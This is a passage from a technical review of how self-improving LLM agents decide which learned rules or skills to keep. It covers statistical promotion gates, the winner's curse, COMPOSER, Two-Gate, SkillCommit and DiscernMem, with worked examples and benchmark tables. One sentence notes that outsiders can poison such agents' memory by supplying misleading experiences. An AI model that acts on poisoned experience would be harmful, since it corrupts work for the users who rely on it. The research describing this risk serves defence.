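Here q is the chance that at least one of the trajectories a model uses to write a rule was produced with a faulty rule in the prompt. If so, α is the chance that the new rule is faulty, and η is the chance that the harness stores it if it is. If these are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, one in ten attempts to write a rule will add a faulty one in this way. Excluding the affected trajectories would reduce q to zero, and a good gate would reduce η. Deleting only the original rule doesn't immediately reduce either, although q may fall as the agent collects new trajectories without that rule.

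Wang, Lou and colleagues showed in *OEP* (2026) that outsiders can exploit this kind of learning by supplying experiences that are locally correct but do not transfer to other tasks.

Direct evidence that harmful rules give rise to more harmful rules is limited. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou flagged a rule as harmful if agents succeeded at least five percentage points less often on tasks where they retrieved it than on other tasks. In most of the six settings, rules written from trajectories that had used a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But a rule used mainly on hard tasks will look harmful by this measure, and so will later rules written from those tasks, even if none of them contains an error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern doesn't establish a cause.

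Anti-Persistence is a proposed memory that stores trajectories and their outcomes but no rules. For each new task, the harness uses results from similar tasks to decide whether to show the agent past trajectories or have a model write guidance from them. The guidance can be a pattern of actions, a broader strategy or a list of mistakes to avoid, and the harness discards it after the task.

The researchers tested this on three models and three benchmarks: ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop, a simulated online store. After ten rounds of learning, the average success rate on held-out tasks was 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for an agent that retrieved stored trajectories, 49.0% for one that retrieved stored rules and 49.3% for one that retrieved both. The number of model calls per task was about the same. Another experiment compared discarding the temporary guidance with keeping it for later tasks:

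| Model and benchmark | Guidance kept | Guidance discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Discarding guidance helped in all four settings, but the gains may not have come from stopping errors from being copied, because guidance that was correct for one task can still do harm on another. Anti-Persistence also keeps the trajectories that bad guidance shaped, so a model could still write the same error into the guidance for a later task.

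A wrong rule doesn't always do much immediate harm. In a test on 30 AppWorld tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 23% without skills, 40% with correct skills and 20% with deliberately incorrect ones. It completed about one fewer task with incorrect skills than with none.

Checking rules before storing them had mixed results. On WebShop, having GPT-5.5 review each new rule raised the success rate of the agent with stored rules from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved rules to Anti-Persistence as a permanent store lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%.

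## How much evidence a rule needs before general use

Promoting a rule means predicting, from a limited number of runs, how it will perform on many later ones. A gate can promote a rule that has no effect or does harm, or it can reject one that would have helped. More runs reduce both errors but take time and money, so the gate's designer has to decide how much evidence is enough.

### What three successes show

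Suppose an agent succeeds on 50% of its tasks and has written 40 candidate rules. Four of them would raise its success rate to 80%, and the other 36 have no effect. The harness tries each rule on three tasks and promotes it if the agent succeeds on all three.

A good rule passes with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, so about 2 of the 4 good rules pass on average. A useless rule passes with probability 0.5³ = 0.125, so an average of 4.5 of the 36 useless rules pass. About 69% of the promoted rules are therefore useless, even though all the promoted rules have perfect records.

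The share of promoted rules that are useless depends heavily on the quality of the candidates. If 20 of the 40 candidates were good, only about 20% of the promoted rules would be useless. An engineer who sees a rule succeed three times out of three doesn't know how many of the candidates are good.

Longer tests help, but the passing score matters too:

| Successes required | Good rules promoted (of 4) | Useless rules promoted (of 36) | Useless share of promoted rules |
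|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 69% |
| 5 of 5 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 46% |
| 10 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 8% |
| At least 15 of 20 | 3.2 | 0.7 | 19% |
| At least 16 of 20 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 8% |

Requiring ten straight successes filters out useless rules about as well as requiring 16 successes in 20 trials, but the 20-trial test keeps six times as many good rules. An agent with a good rule still fails one task in five, so a long test that allows no failures will reject most good rules.

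### How many trials a small gain requires

A gain of 30 percentage points is large, and smaller gains are harder to tell from luck. Hoeffding's inequality gives a safe estimate of the number of trials. If n independent results each lie between 0 and 1, then

P(measured average − true average ≥ t) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

Suppose an engineer knows the agent's success rate without any new rule, and promotes every rule that measures at least 10 points better. To keep the chance that any of the 40 candidates passes by luck below 5%, the engineer can allow each one an error of 0.05/40 = 0.00125. Setting e^(−2n × 0.1²) equal to 0.00125 gives

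n = ln(800) / 0.02 ≈ 334

Each rule therefore needs about 334 trials, or more than 13,000 for all 40. Testing 400 candidates would raise the requirement only to about 449 trials each. The size of the gain matters much more, since a 30-point threshold needs 37 trials per rule and a 5-point threshold needs 1,337.

These 334 trials guard against promoting useless rules, but they can miss good ones. A rule with a true gain of exactly 10 points will measure below 10 about half the time, and the gate will reject it. To promote such a rule 95% of the time with the same protection, the engineer would have to lower the threshold to about 6 points and run about 930 trials. If the engineer also has to measure the success rate without the rule, a 10-point threshold takes about 668 runs with the rule and 668 without it. These counts are conservative because Hoeffding's inequality covers any results between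 0 and 1. For an agent that succeeds half the time, a normal approximation gives about 230 trials instead of 334.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the tasks the agent will use the rule on. The bookkeeping agent could import 334 files in Leeds and still have no evidence about whether the rule works in Chicago. For a decision about whether to use the rule with all clients, those imports are closer to one observation than to 334.

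### Why the best candidate disappoints

When a harness tests several rules and keeps the one with the highest score, the winner is usually partly lucky. Its measured gain therefore tends to exceed its true gain, an effect that statisticians call the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average excess when the harness tests the candidates on fresh tasks:

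(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured gains, and h² is the share of the variance in those gains that comes from real differences between the rules. The last factor, κ, is the average of the highest of K draws from a standard normal distribution, where K is the number of candidates. For 40 candidates, κ is about 2.16.

Suppose all 40 rules are useless and the agent tries each one 20 times, succeeding half the time. Then h² is zero and σ is about 11 points, so the top-scoring rule will appear to help by about 24 points. With 334 trials per rule, it will still appear to help by about 6 points.

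The bias can be worse for rules that pass a gate. Suppose a rule lowers the success rate by 5 points, and the measurement has a standard deviation of 5 points. The measurement will show a gain about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured gain averages 2.6 points, which is 7.6 points too high.

### COMPOSER's answer

Researchers in automated planning faced the same decision decades ago. Their programs learned control rules, which specified which options a planner should skip. A rule could reduce searching, but the planner had to spend time checking whether the rule applied. Some planners became slower as they learned, which researchers called the utility problem. *COMPOSER* (Gratch and DeJong, 1992) treated adopting each rule as a statistical test.

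COMPOSER estimates a rule's incremental utility, which is the average planning time the rule would save if added to the rules already in use. The average covers all the problems the planner has to solve, so a useful rule may still slow it down on some of them. A rule's utility also depends on the other rules. If the bookkeeping agent gained a tool that detects date formats, the Leeds rule would lose its value even though the bank and the ledger had not changed.

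COMPOSER solves each problem only once, because running it with and without every candidate rule would have taken too long. During that run, it records where each rule would have applied, without acting on it. It then adds up the time spent on paths the rule would have cut off and subtracts the time needed to check the rule's conditions.

After each problem, COMPOSER updates every candidate's average saving X and standard deviation V. It has enough evidence about a rule once the number of problems n satisfies

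n > a² × (V / X)²

where a is about 1.645 for the 90% confidence that Gratch and DeJong used. If a rule saves 2 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 5, COMPOSER needs about 17 problems. If it saves only half a second with the same standard deviation, COMPOSER needs about 271.

COMPOSER then drops candidate rules that have proved harmful and adopts the one with the highest saving among those that have proved useful. After each adoption, it discards the statistics for all remaining candidates, because they were measured on the planner without the new rule. Dropping a candidate doesn't change the planner, so COMPOSER keeps the other statistics.

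Gratch and DeJong compared COMPOSER with four other methods for adopting rules in three planning domains, using 100 training problems in each. COMPOSER produced the fastest planner in two of them. In the third, it adopted no rules, apparently because none of the available ones helped, while three of the other methods kept a rule that made the planner much slower.

The test does not fully correct for the number of candidate rules. Gratch and DeJong acknowledge that adopting the first rule to reach significance can raise the overall error rate, but they had not found this effect significant in practice. The effect could be significant when there are 40 candidates and few are good, as in the example above.

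### Gains on failures against losses on successes

A new rule usually comes from a failure, so a harness may test it mainly on tasks the agent failed before. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition that guarantees the gains on those tasks outweigh any losses on tasks the agent already solved.

Let Z be the share of the agent's runs that fail. Let λ be the least that the change adds to overall success by fixing failures, and δ the most that success rates on previously solved tasks change on average, counting rises and falls alike. In the worst case, all of that change is loss. The change therefore improves the agent overall if

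λ > (1 − Z) × δ

Suppose an agent fails 30% of its tasks, and a rule lets it solve a fifth of the tasks it was failing. This adds 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 to overall success. If success rates on the other 70% of tasks change by at most 0.05 on average, the agent loses at most 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035, which leaves a gain of at least 0.025. If they could change by 0.10, the agent could lose 0.07, more than the 0.06 it gains, so the condition would no longer guarantee an improvement, though the rule might still help.

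A real gate has only estimates of these quantities. The Two-Gate rule therefore requires the estimated gain from failures to reach a threshold τ and the estimated change on solved tasks to stay within δ. It also requires a positive result after allowing for measurement error:

Δ = τ − ε_L − (1 − Ẑ + ε_Z)(δ + ε_D) > 0

Ẑ is the estimated failure rate, and the three ε terms are error limits for the gain, the failure rate and the change on solved tasks. If τ = 0.06, δ = 0.05, Ẑ = 0.30 and all three error limits are 0.01, then Δ = 0.06 − 0.01 − 0.71 × 0.06 ≈ 0.007, so a rule can pass the gate. If the error limits are 0.02 instead, Δ ≈ −0.010 and the gate must reject the rule.

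Cai and colleagues prove that the probability of promoting a rule whose true gain is below Δ is at most β, the total chance that any of the error limits fails. If the βs for a series of decisions add up to 5%, the agent improves by at least the sum of the Δs of the adopted changes with at least 95% probability. But β limits the chance of error for each candidate, not the share of promoted rules that are bad. A gate with a β of 5% could still promote an average of up to 1.8 of the 36 useless rules in the earlier example.

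The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The validation tasks represent what users ask for, and users' requests do not change in response to the agent.
- The tasks that inspired a rule are separate from the ones that test it.
- The score measures what users want. If it can be off by some amount, the guaranteed gain falls by twice that amount.
- The harness runs both the old and the new version afresh on the test tasks.
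- After every adoption, the harness collects new records of which tasks the agent fails.

The fourth assumption prevents crediting a rule for successes that are due to chance. If an agent solves certain tasks half the time and retries 30 that it failed, it will solve about 15 of them even with a useless rule. Rerunning the old version on the same 30 tasks would show that it does about as well without the rule.

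The guarantee also covers only the average, so a rule can meet it while seriously harming a small group. If solved tasks change by 0.05 on average and one client accounts for 5% of them, the whole change could fall on that client. The date rule could ruin every import in Chicago and still pass both gates. Cai and colleagues describe a stricter condition that protects every group above a chosen size, but in the worst case the number of observations it needs is inversely proportional to that size.

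Even the basic rule can require an impractical number of runs. Suppose an engineer runs both versions 100 times on every task. At a 5% error level, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error in each measured success rate to 13.6 percentage points, so the measured difference between the versions could be off by 27 points. Two-Gate's basic error terms assume the worst case on every task at once. For an agent that fails 30% of the time, they add up to at least 0.35. Fixing every failure would raise the success rate by only 0.30, so the gate would reject even a rule that did this.

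There is also a ceiling above which Two-Gate can't approve any improvement. The agent's average score J must satisfy

J < 1 − (1 − Z)δ − ε

where ε combines the measurement errors. If each task simply succeeds or fails, δ is 0.05 and measurement is perfect, the gate stops working once the agent succeeds about 95% of the time. With ε at 0.03, it stops at about 92%. So few failures remain that fixing all of them could not make up for the loss the gate allows for.

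This limit comes from the gate, not the agent. Cai and colleagues propose a second rule that subtracts each candidate's own estimated losses instead of the largest change allowed. This rule can approve improvements above the ceiling, but the remaining gains are small and take more runs to measure. In the worst case, the number of runs needed grows at least in inverse proportion to the distance from a perfect score.

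### Noise in working gates

Many existing gates don't account for chance. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has an agent propose edits to its own harness and tests each one on two sets of tasks. The gate accepts an edit if neither pass rate falls and at least one rises. An edit with no effect has roughly a one in four chance of passing, because each pass rate is about as likely to rise as to fall.

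The harness then merges all the accepted edits, even though it tested them only separately. Final pass rates rose on both sets in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. For example, GLM-5's pass rate went from 42.9% to 57.1% on the held-out part of a set of command-line tasks. But the harness used the held-out scores in deciding which edits to accept, so those scores probably overstate the gains.

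Zhao and colleagues' agent has skills for deciding what to remember. Their baseline gate keeps a new skill whenever the library's total reward rises. They report that skills were accepted or rejected on reward differences of 0.006 to 0.02, while each reward estimate had a standard error of about 0.004. If the errors are independent, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of about 0.0057. A skill with no effect would then appear to raise the reward by 0.006 or more about 15% of the time. A difference of 0.02 is much harder to explain by chance, so the paper's description of the libraries as statistically indistinguishable fits only the smaller differences.

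The gate accepted one skill, for recording people's preferred activities, by a margin of 0.006. In the removal test described earlier, the skill's estimated contribution was −0.005. That test is accurate only to within about 0.04, so the skill may have helped a little, harmed a little or done nothing. Measuring a contribution of 0.006 would take about 14,000 questions instead of 314.

Zhao and colleagues use the term coalition pollution for what happens when a gate keeps useless or harmful skills because the library's total score went up. They also prove that the totals before and after adding a skill cannot reveal whether the library contains a harmful one. Suppose a library contains skills A and B, and the agent adds C:

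| Success rate | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 60% |
| A, B and C | 64% | 64% |
| B and C, without A | 60% | 70% |

A gate that compares only the totals uses just the first two rows, which are identical in both cases. The third row shows that A adds 4 points in the first case and subtracts 6 in the second. Repeating the first two measurements would make them more precise but would never reveal this difference, so the harness has to test the library without A.

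The theorem is about the other skills in the library. A perfectly accurate gate would still measure the new skill's own contribution correctly. In the researchers' library, only the fact-saving skill had an effect clearly different from zero, and it was positive. So the measurements show that a gate can admit a skill with no detectable benefit, but they don't show that the library contained a harmful one.

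The proposed gate also tests random subsets of the library to estimate how much a candidate contributes alongside different entries. This provides the missing kind of information, but each estimate is still subject to the same noise.

### What happens without a gate

Testing changes before accepting them can still be much better than not testing them, even if the test is noisy. *CoTrace* (2026) alternates between changing an agent's harness and training its model. It tests each change on 102 tasks that it never uses to develop changes, and accepts the change if the agent newly solves more tasks than it newly fails. In an experiment with a small model, five rounds of harness changes without this test cut the success rate from 26.7% to 0.0%. With the test, the rate stayed between 23% and 29%.

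The experiment compared one series of changes with the gate and one without, so it doesn't show how often an ungated agent would collapse. A fall to zero suggests that the changes broke the harness, a failure that even a crude test would catch. In this experiment, the gate prevented a decline but didn't clearly improve performance.

Smaller effects are harder to judge. Across eight series, 17 harness changes beat their competitors on the tasks used to develop them, but only 9 of the 17 did better than the existing harness on the 102 promotion tasks. The average gain was 0.18 tasks. Repeated measurements of the same agent typically varied by about two tasks, so a net gain of one, if it is enough for promotion, will often lead to changes being promoted because of noise. CoTrace accepted one harness change after three new successes and one new failure. When four results change, a harness change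 with no effect would do at least that well 31% of the time.

### Measuring again after a rule passes

A winning score is usually too high, so a harness should not use it as the baseline for the next decision. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) measure the agent again after every accepted change. Their agent plans trips, and a program scores the plans from 0 to 1. They average each score over four runs on 48 tasks and treat differences below 0.035 as noise.

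They calculate that picking the highest score from 10 to 30 candidates can inflate that score by up to 0.05 to 0.06 on average if each score comes from a single run, which is more than their threshold for noise. Averaging four runs halves the inflation to at most 0.025 to 0.030. Without a second measurement, the next candidate might have to match a score that the current harness could not reliably reach. A second measurement removes this bias, but it can still be too high or too low by chance.

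Their gate is lenient, allowing the average score to fall by up to 0.02, though it also checks for problems such as repeated calls to the same tool. With the model Qwen3.5-4B, 18 of 26 candidates passed. Yet the final harness raised the score from about 0.16 to 0.30 on 72 tasks that were not used in any decision. A lenient gate can evidently work when many of the candidates are good, and testing on separate tasks makes it possible to check whether it did.

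HarnessLens, the system in *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), adds a confirmation test before it accepts a change. A model first chooses at least five tasks that relate to the proposed change or might reveal damage from it. If the change seems to help and does no visible harm, a program assembles a second batch of new tasks, plus at most two from earlier tests that need rechecking. The program gives priority to kinds of tasks that the first batch did not cover. The harness runs the old and new versions on both batches.

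A second batch tests whether the first result was luck. If it includes new kinds of tasks, it also tests whether the rule works more widely. For the date rule, the first batch might contain only imports with the problem seen in Leeds, while the second might include an import from Chicago. Batches this small can expose a large failure but can't measure a small gain, so HarnessLens also has a model read the trajectories for evidence that the change had its intended effect.

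Across three test harnesses, HarnessLens improved average results on separate test tasks by 7.6% to 13.6%. It was limited to 200 task runs and model sessions combined, while the three competing methods could use between 300 and 4,800 task runs. These results support the system as a whole, but the comparison with other methods does not isolate the effect of the confirmation batch.

### What strict gates cost

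A strict evidence requirement will reject useful rules when too little evidence is available. Gratch and DeJong also tested a version of PALO, which resembles COMPOSER but has a stronger guarantee that covers the total error across all adoptions. It adopted nothing in the 100 training problems. They then let it continue until it adopted one rule or had used 10,000 problems. In one domain, it eventually did better than COMPOSER, but it needed far more training. Harmful candidate rules also stayed under consideration longer, and checking them slowed work on every training problem.

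Cai and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tested 288 proposed changes to an agent that writes data analysis code. A version of their gate based on confidence intervals approved only two. On separate tasks, 26% to 38.5% of the proposals from each of three generation methods appeared to meet the target. Many of those may have met it by chance, because each estimate used only 56 tasks with three runs per version, and the 90% interval for the 26% figure ran from 3% to 48%.

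The gate rejected one change that turned out to be good. It had estimated that the change added 0.146 to overall success by fixing failures, but the lower confidence limit was 0.038, below the target of 0.05. New runs showed that the change raised overall success on the separate tasks by at least 0.056.

A harness can save runs by stopping each test once the answer is clear. With an ordinary test, checking the result repeatedly and stopping as soon as it looks good raises the chance of a false promotion. *PACE* (2026) avoids this with an anytime-valid test, which keeps the error rate within its limit no matter when the harness stops.

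Such a test can work like a bet. The harness runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and looks at those where only one succeeds. If the new version is no better, it wins at most half of these on average. The harness starts with one unit of imaginary money and stakes half of what it has on the new version each time, so a win multiplies its money by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. If the new version is no better, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%, so the harness can promote the rule at that point with that limit on error. Eight straight wins would be enough, but a smaller advantage would take longer to show.

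PACE limits the chance of a mistake in each decision, but not over a whole series of decisions. With a 5% limit per decision, it could still promote up to 1.8 of the 36 useless rules on average, compared with 4.5 if promotion required three successes out of three. A stricter variant that also controlled errors across decisions sometimes missed the one real improvement.

Testing can also take up much of the computing time spent on improving an agent. In CoTrace, evaluations took 37% to 57% of that time. One pass through the 102 promotion tasks took one and a half to two hours on a machine with eight graphics processors. At that rate, running 334 trials for each of 40 rules would take eight to eleven days.

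## How to widen a rule's scope step by step

An engineer has to test the date rule with banks and ledgers that order dates differently, because more imports in Leeds can't show whether the rule works for other clients.

*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a rule passes its tests in one setting and the agent then uses it everywhere. The agent repairs short programs from nine families, such as programs that mishandle boundary cases or put items in the wrong order. A model writes an instruction based on one family's failures, and a gate accepts it if the agent does better on fresh tasks from that family and no worse on families it has already met. In all eight runs, the first instruction was about boundary cases, and the gate accepted it when there were no earlier families to check.

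On a scale from 0 to 1, this instruction raised the average score on boundary tasks by 0.398 but lowered the scores on four other families by 0.117 to 0.461. Cheng and colleagues then used the same recorded outputs to calculate the result of limiting the instruction to boundary tasks:

| Where the agent used the accepted instruction | Average score over the run | Runs in which it lowered the overall score |
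|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.775 | – |
| On every family | 0.713 | 6 of 8 |
| Only on its own family | 0.816 | 0 of 8 |

The zero in the bottom row partly follows from the setup, because limiting the instruction leaves the other families' scores unchanged. The middle row is more informative, since it shows that an instruction can pass a careful test and still make the agent perform worse than it would with no instruction.

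A narrow scope also limits the harm a bad instruction can do. In 27 more runs with the families in varying order, the strict gate accepted 63 family-specific instructions and the agent ended with a score of 0.862. A looser gate accepted 287, of which 11 lowered the next score, but the agent ended at 0.953. When the agent used accepted instructions on every family, the looser gate gave worse average results than the strict one.

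These results depend on knowing which family each task belongs to, and the harness had the correct labels. When it had to learn to recognize the families, the average score fell from 0.848 to 0.810. With another model, GPT-OSS-120B, the gate accepted only one or two instructions in total, and scope made no clear difference.

A rule meant for all task families should pass a test on each one. *EvoMoSkill* (2026) stores narrow and general skills separately. When it edits a general skill, it tests the new version against the old one on all six families of household tasks in ALFWorld. Across seven accepted edits, the new version did worse in 2 of the 42 comparisons, by one task each time. The method had already rejected edits with larger losses, so these results don't show how the accepted edits would do on a seventh family.

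### From one repaired task to a shared skill

He and Yang (2026), in *SkillCommit*, propose a method that starts with the narrowest possible scope and widens it only after further tests. It works as follows:

1. The agent fails a task. A teacher model, which can be the same model with access to the correct answer, works out a successful solution and writes a short fix. SkillCommit discards any fix that contains the answer.
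2. The agent retries the task with the fix. If it fails again, the teacher revises the fix, up to three attempts in all. This produced a working fix for 88% of failed tasks.
3. SkillCommit finds up to four existing skills with similar wording and tests whether the new fix and an existing skill work on each other's tasks. If they do, a model judges whether both work for the same reason.
4. If no existing skill fits, SkillCommit looks for a group of unmerged fixes in which one fix solves the tasks of all the others.
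5. A model writes a merged skill, and the agent must solve every source task with it. The model gets three attempts at this too.

The test in step 3 uses a compatibility score:

C(p, q) = [ρ(p, x) + Σⱼ ρ(q, xⱼ)] / (1 + |W|)

Here p is the existing skill, q is the new fix, and x is the task that q came from. W is a set of at most two tasks xⱼ that p already covers. ρ is 1 if the agent solves a given task with a given skill or fix, and 0 if it doesn't.

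Suppose the bookkeeping agent has a date skill that covers Leeds and York, and an import then fails for a shop in Cardiff. The new fix is "Swap day and month in the first column." The existing skill works on the Cardiff file. The new fix works in Leeds but not in York, where the dates are in the third column. The score is

C = (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.67

This just meets the cutoff of 2/3, so a model checks whether the two share a mechanism. They do, because all three files need their dates reordered in the same way. The merged skill must first find the date column and then work for all three clients.

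With two old tasks, the cutoff allows any one of the three runs to fail, including the run of the existing skill on the new task. The score is therefore only a filter, and the final replay has to catch what it misses. On RuleArena, one of the three benchmarks, He and Yang instead require the existing skill to solve the new task.

Each merged skill has three fields. One skill from the experiments deals with basketball teams that make several trades or signings under the league's salary rules:

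| Field | Content of the basketball skill, shortened |
|---|---|
| When | A team makes several moves in the same salary year |
| Repair | Process the moves in order and update the team's salary and remaining options after each one |
| Avoid when | There is only one move, or the moves do not affect each other |

If the agent solves every source task in the final replay, SkillCommit commits the merged skill, which replaces the version it expands. If the agent solves only some of them, SkillCommit can split off a skill for those tasks, provided there are at least two or three, depending on the benchmark, and the agent solves them again. Otherwise, SkillCommit rejects the merged skill, leaves the library as it was, and keeps the new fix for tasks like the one it came from.

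In one case, three versions of a proposed skill solved five, six and four of seven source tasks. SkillCommit chose the second version, limited it to the six tasks it had solved, and reran those tasks. All six succeeded, so SkillCommit saved the result as a separate skill and left the older skill unchanged.

### What SkillCommit gained

He and Yang tested SkillCommit on airline and basketball rules, two kinds of legal question, logic puzzles and ciphers. They compared it with six other methods, including SkillCAT, which also replays fixes on their source tasks, and GSE, which replays earlier tasks that a change might affect. These are the average scores over the six kinds of task:

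| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3.5-9B, using skills written by the 35B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 68.2 | 47.3 | 36.9 |
| ExpeL | 73.1 | 43.1 | 38.2 |
| ReasoningBank | 62.8 | 42.3 | 38.6 |
| ACE | 63.9 | 46.3 | 34.4 |
| Trace2Skill | 63.3 | 49.2 | 41.6 |
| SkillCAT | 70.8 | 41.8 | 35.9 |
| GSE | 73.7 | 48.4 | 43.2 |
| SkillCommit | 87.8 | 77.3 | 69.6 |

Half of the 18 results for rival methods are below the score without skills, including ACE's results for all three models. On the airline tasks, SkillCommit and ExpeL each corrected 24 of DeepSeek's errors, but ExpeL also introduced eight new ones, while SkillCommit introduced none.

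The comparison does not isolate the effect of carefully widening a rule's scope. SkillCommit's teacher has access to the correct answers, whereas ReasoningBank evaluates its own outputs. He and Yang also adapted the other methods to these tasks themselves and did not report how much results vary between runs.

They removed parts of SkillCommit to see which ones mattered. This table gives DeepSeek's results on 45 basketball tasks and on one kind of legal question:

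| Version | Basketball tasks solved | Legal score |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 32 | 96.0 |
| Without testing and revising the first fixes | 24 | 91.4 |
| Without compatibility grouping | 19 | 88.9 |
| Without testing the merged skill | 22 | 89.1 |
| Single-task fixes only | 15 | 87.0 |
| No skill | 13 | 86.3 |

The second and third removals differ by three basketball tasks, too few to rank them. With single-task fixes, the agent solved only two more tasks than with no skill, so a scope that is too narrow wastes most of what the agent has learned.

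The method also needs correct answers and tasks that the agent can safely repeat. The bookkeeping agent would need a copy of each client's ledger and a reliable set of books to check against. Building the library for the basketball tasks took 952 model calls and 7.7 million tokens, more than ExpeL used but about half as much as ACE used.

### Why old tasks can't show that a rule is safe

Replaying source tasks shows only that a merged skill still does what its parts did (retention), not how it affects other tasks. Suppose the merged date skill omits its condition and applies to every bank import. It would still work in Leeds, York and Cardiff, so SkillCommit would commit it, and the agent would then corrupt the Chicago ledger.

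More source tasks might not expose this problem. SkillCommit creates fixes only from failures, and the Chicago import succeeds without a skill, so it would never become a source task. For the same reason, the replays don't test the "avoid when" field on tasks the agent would solve without a skill. He and Yang acknowledge that replay cannot certify every task a skill's conditions cover.

A useless fix can also pass replay, because SkillCommit doesn't rerun the failed task without the fix for comparison. If the agent solves a task half the time by chance, a useless fix would pass within three independent attempts 87.5% of the time. It is less likely to keep passing if it is also tested on other clients' imports.

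Hao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, include the missing comparison. Their system, DiscernMem, stores rules for teams of agents, each with its own role. After a task, it reruns the team with only one rule and with no rules. A new rule is provisional and becomes active once tests on at least two tasks other than its source show a positive average effect and no harmful result. DiscernMem widens the conditions for using a rule only after the rule has helped on at least two different tasks.

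It can also learn when to avoid a rule. Under one rule, an answer-checking agent kept only the film's credited director when several were listed. The agent later applied the rule to a question about a film's composer and rejected the correct answer. DiscernMem classified this as a problem of scope and left the rule's text unchanged, and the rule later helped with questions about directors. In Chicago, the same comparison would show that the import works only without the date rule. But avoidance conditions are permanent, so one that is too broad will keep blocking the rule where it would help.

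The measured benefit is smaller than it appears in the paper's main table. With one type of agent team, DiscernMem scored 29.2 on planning and 81.6 on coding, about 13 points above each of the table's no-memory scores, which came from another paper. In Hao and colleagues' own system, the agents scored 26.4 and 80.8 without memory, so the gains were closer to 3 points and 1 point.

### Old tasks against changed ones

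A rule can prove too broad even on new tasks of the same kind. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, tested 36 skills from six methods. Of the 21 that improved results on their training tasks, 5 kept the whole gain on new tasks, 13 kept part of it and 3 kept none. Some shrinkage is expected, since skills that did well in training did so partly by luck. But one edit removed a condition, changing an instruction to create a summary file when a task requires one into an instruction to always create it. The success rate rose by 5 points on training tasks and fell by 5 on new ones.

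*SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) deliberately changes the conditions under which an agent applies its skills. The benchmark has 180 tasks in 30 families. In each family, an agent learns from three tasks, and the harness then freezes its skills. The agent retries those three tasks and attempts three changed ones. The first changed task hides the need for the skill inside a broader request, the second offers a misleading shortcut that passes superficial checks, and the third requires combining several skills.

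Claude Opus 4.6 solved 38.9% of the learning tasks without skills and 48.9% when it retried them with skills it had written. On the changed tasks, its success rate fell from 37.8% to 32.2%. The pattern is similar in the averages for all ten models:

| Tasks | No memory | Self-written skills | Past trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning tasks | 40.1% | 44.1% | 48.2% |
| All changed tasks | 34.7% | 32.1% | 37.6% |
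| Broader request | 38.3% | 37.0% | about 42% |
| Misleading shortcut | 43.7% | 38.3% | 44.7% |
| Combined skills | 22.0% | 21.0% | 25.7% |

Most of the loss came from the tasks with misleading shortcuts. Each of the last three rows covers only 30 tasks per model, so results for individual models are noisy. But self-written skills lowered the success rate on changed tasks for eight of the ten models and raised it for one. These agents revised their skills only after failures. When they revised them after every learning task, the average on changed tasks was 0.4 points above the result without memory, so the effect also depends on how an agent updates its skills.

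Agents did better with past trajectories than with skills they wrote themselves, on both old and changed tasks. Lei and colleagues conclude that agents lose useful details when they turn experience into skills, as in the earlier experiments on summarizing.

GSO, a system by Piao and colleagues, avoids the problem of widening a skill's scope because it doesn't reuse skills. It keeps a general guide to writing skills, writes a new skill for each task and then discards it. GSO beat the best existing method on all six benchmarks, by 4.3 to 22.5 points, though it also checked its output and could retry once, which the other methods could not.

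### Judging a rule by its wording

Running tests takes substantial resources, so some systems first check a rule's text. Before DiscernMem stores a rule, a model must decide whether the rule would stay useful without the original task's names, values, answers, code and wording. *SkillsVote* (2026) similarly tells its skill-writing model to leave out facts and file locations specific to one task. It also warns against merging two pieces of knowledge just because they were used in the same task. In *FilingLoop* (2026), which concerns agents that review company filings, a program rejects skills containing known company names or identifiers.

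These checks catch memorized answers but can't establish that a rule transfers. "Swap day and month before import" contains no names or values, so it would pass. If the rule began "For the Leeds wholesaler", deleting the name would remove the only limit on its scope. DiscernMem's instructions also call for conditions of use, but a model can't verify them from the text alone.

Reading can still help to compare finished skills. Piao and colleagues' judge scored each skill on criteria such as whether it specified when its rules applied, and agreed with the test results on 108 of 126 pairs. Huang and colleagues had found GPT-5.4 no better than chance until they gave it criteria. But Piao and colleagues' judge predicted the effects of single edits poorly. It correctly classified the summary-file edit as harmful, but did the same with an edit that raised the success rate on new tasks by 10 points.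 A harness has to decide on single edits, so it still needs to test them by running them.

The score in *Break It Down, Pass It On*, which also takes the tasks into account, multiplies two measures based on embeddings:

utility = specificity × abstractness

Specificity is the probability that a skill is closer to its nearest task than two random tasks are to each other. Abstractness measures how evenly the skill's similarity is spread across all the tasks. The researchers grouped tasks by the average utility of the skills retrieved for them, and one kind of agent succeeded on 14.0% of tasks in the lowest group and 24.5% in the highest. But the date rule could score well on both specificity and abstractness, because it resembles every request to import a bank file, including the one from Chicago.

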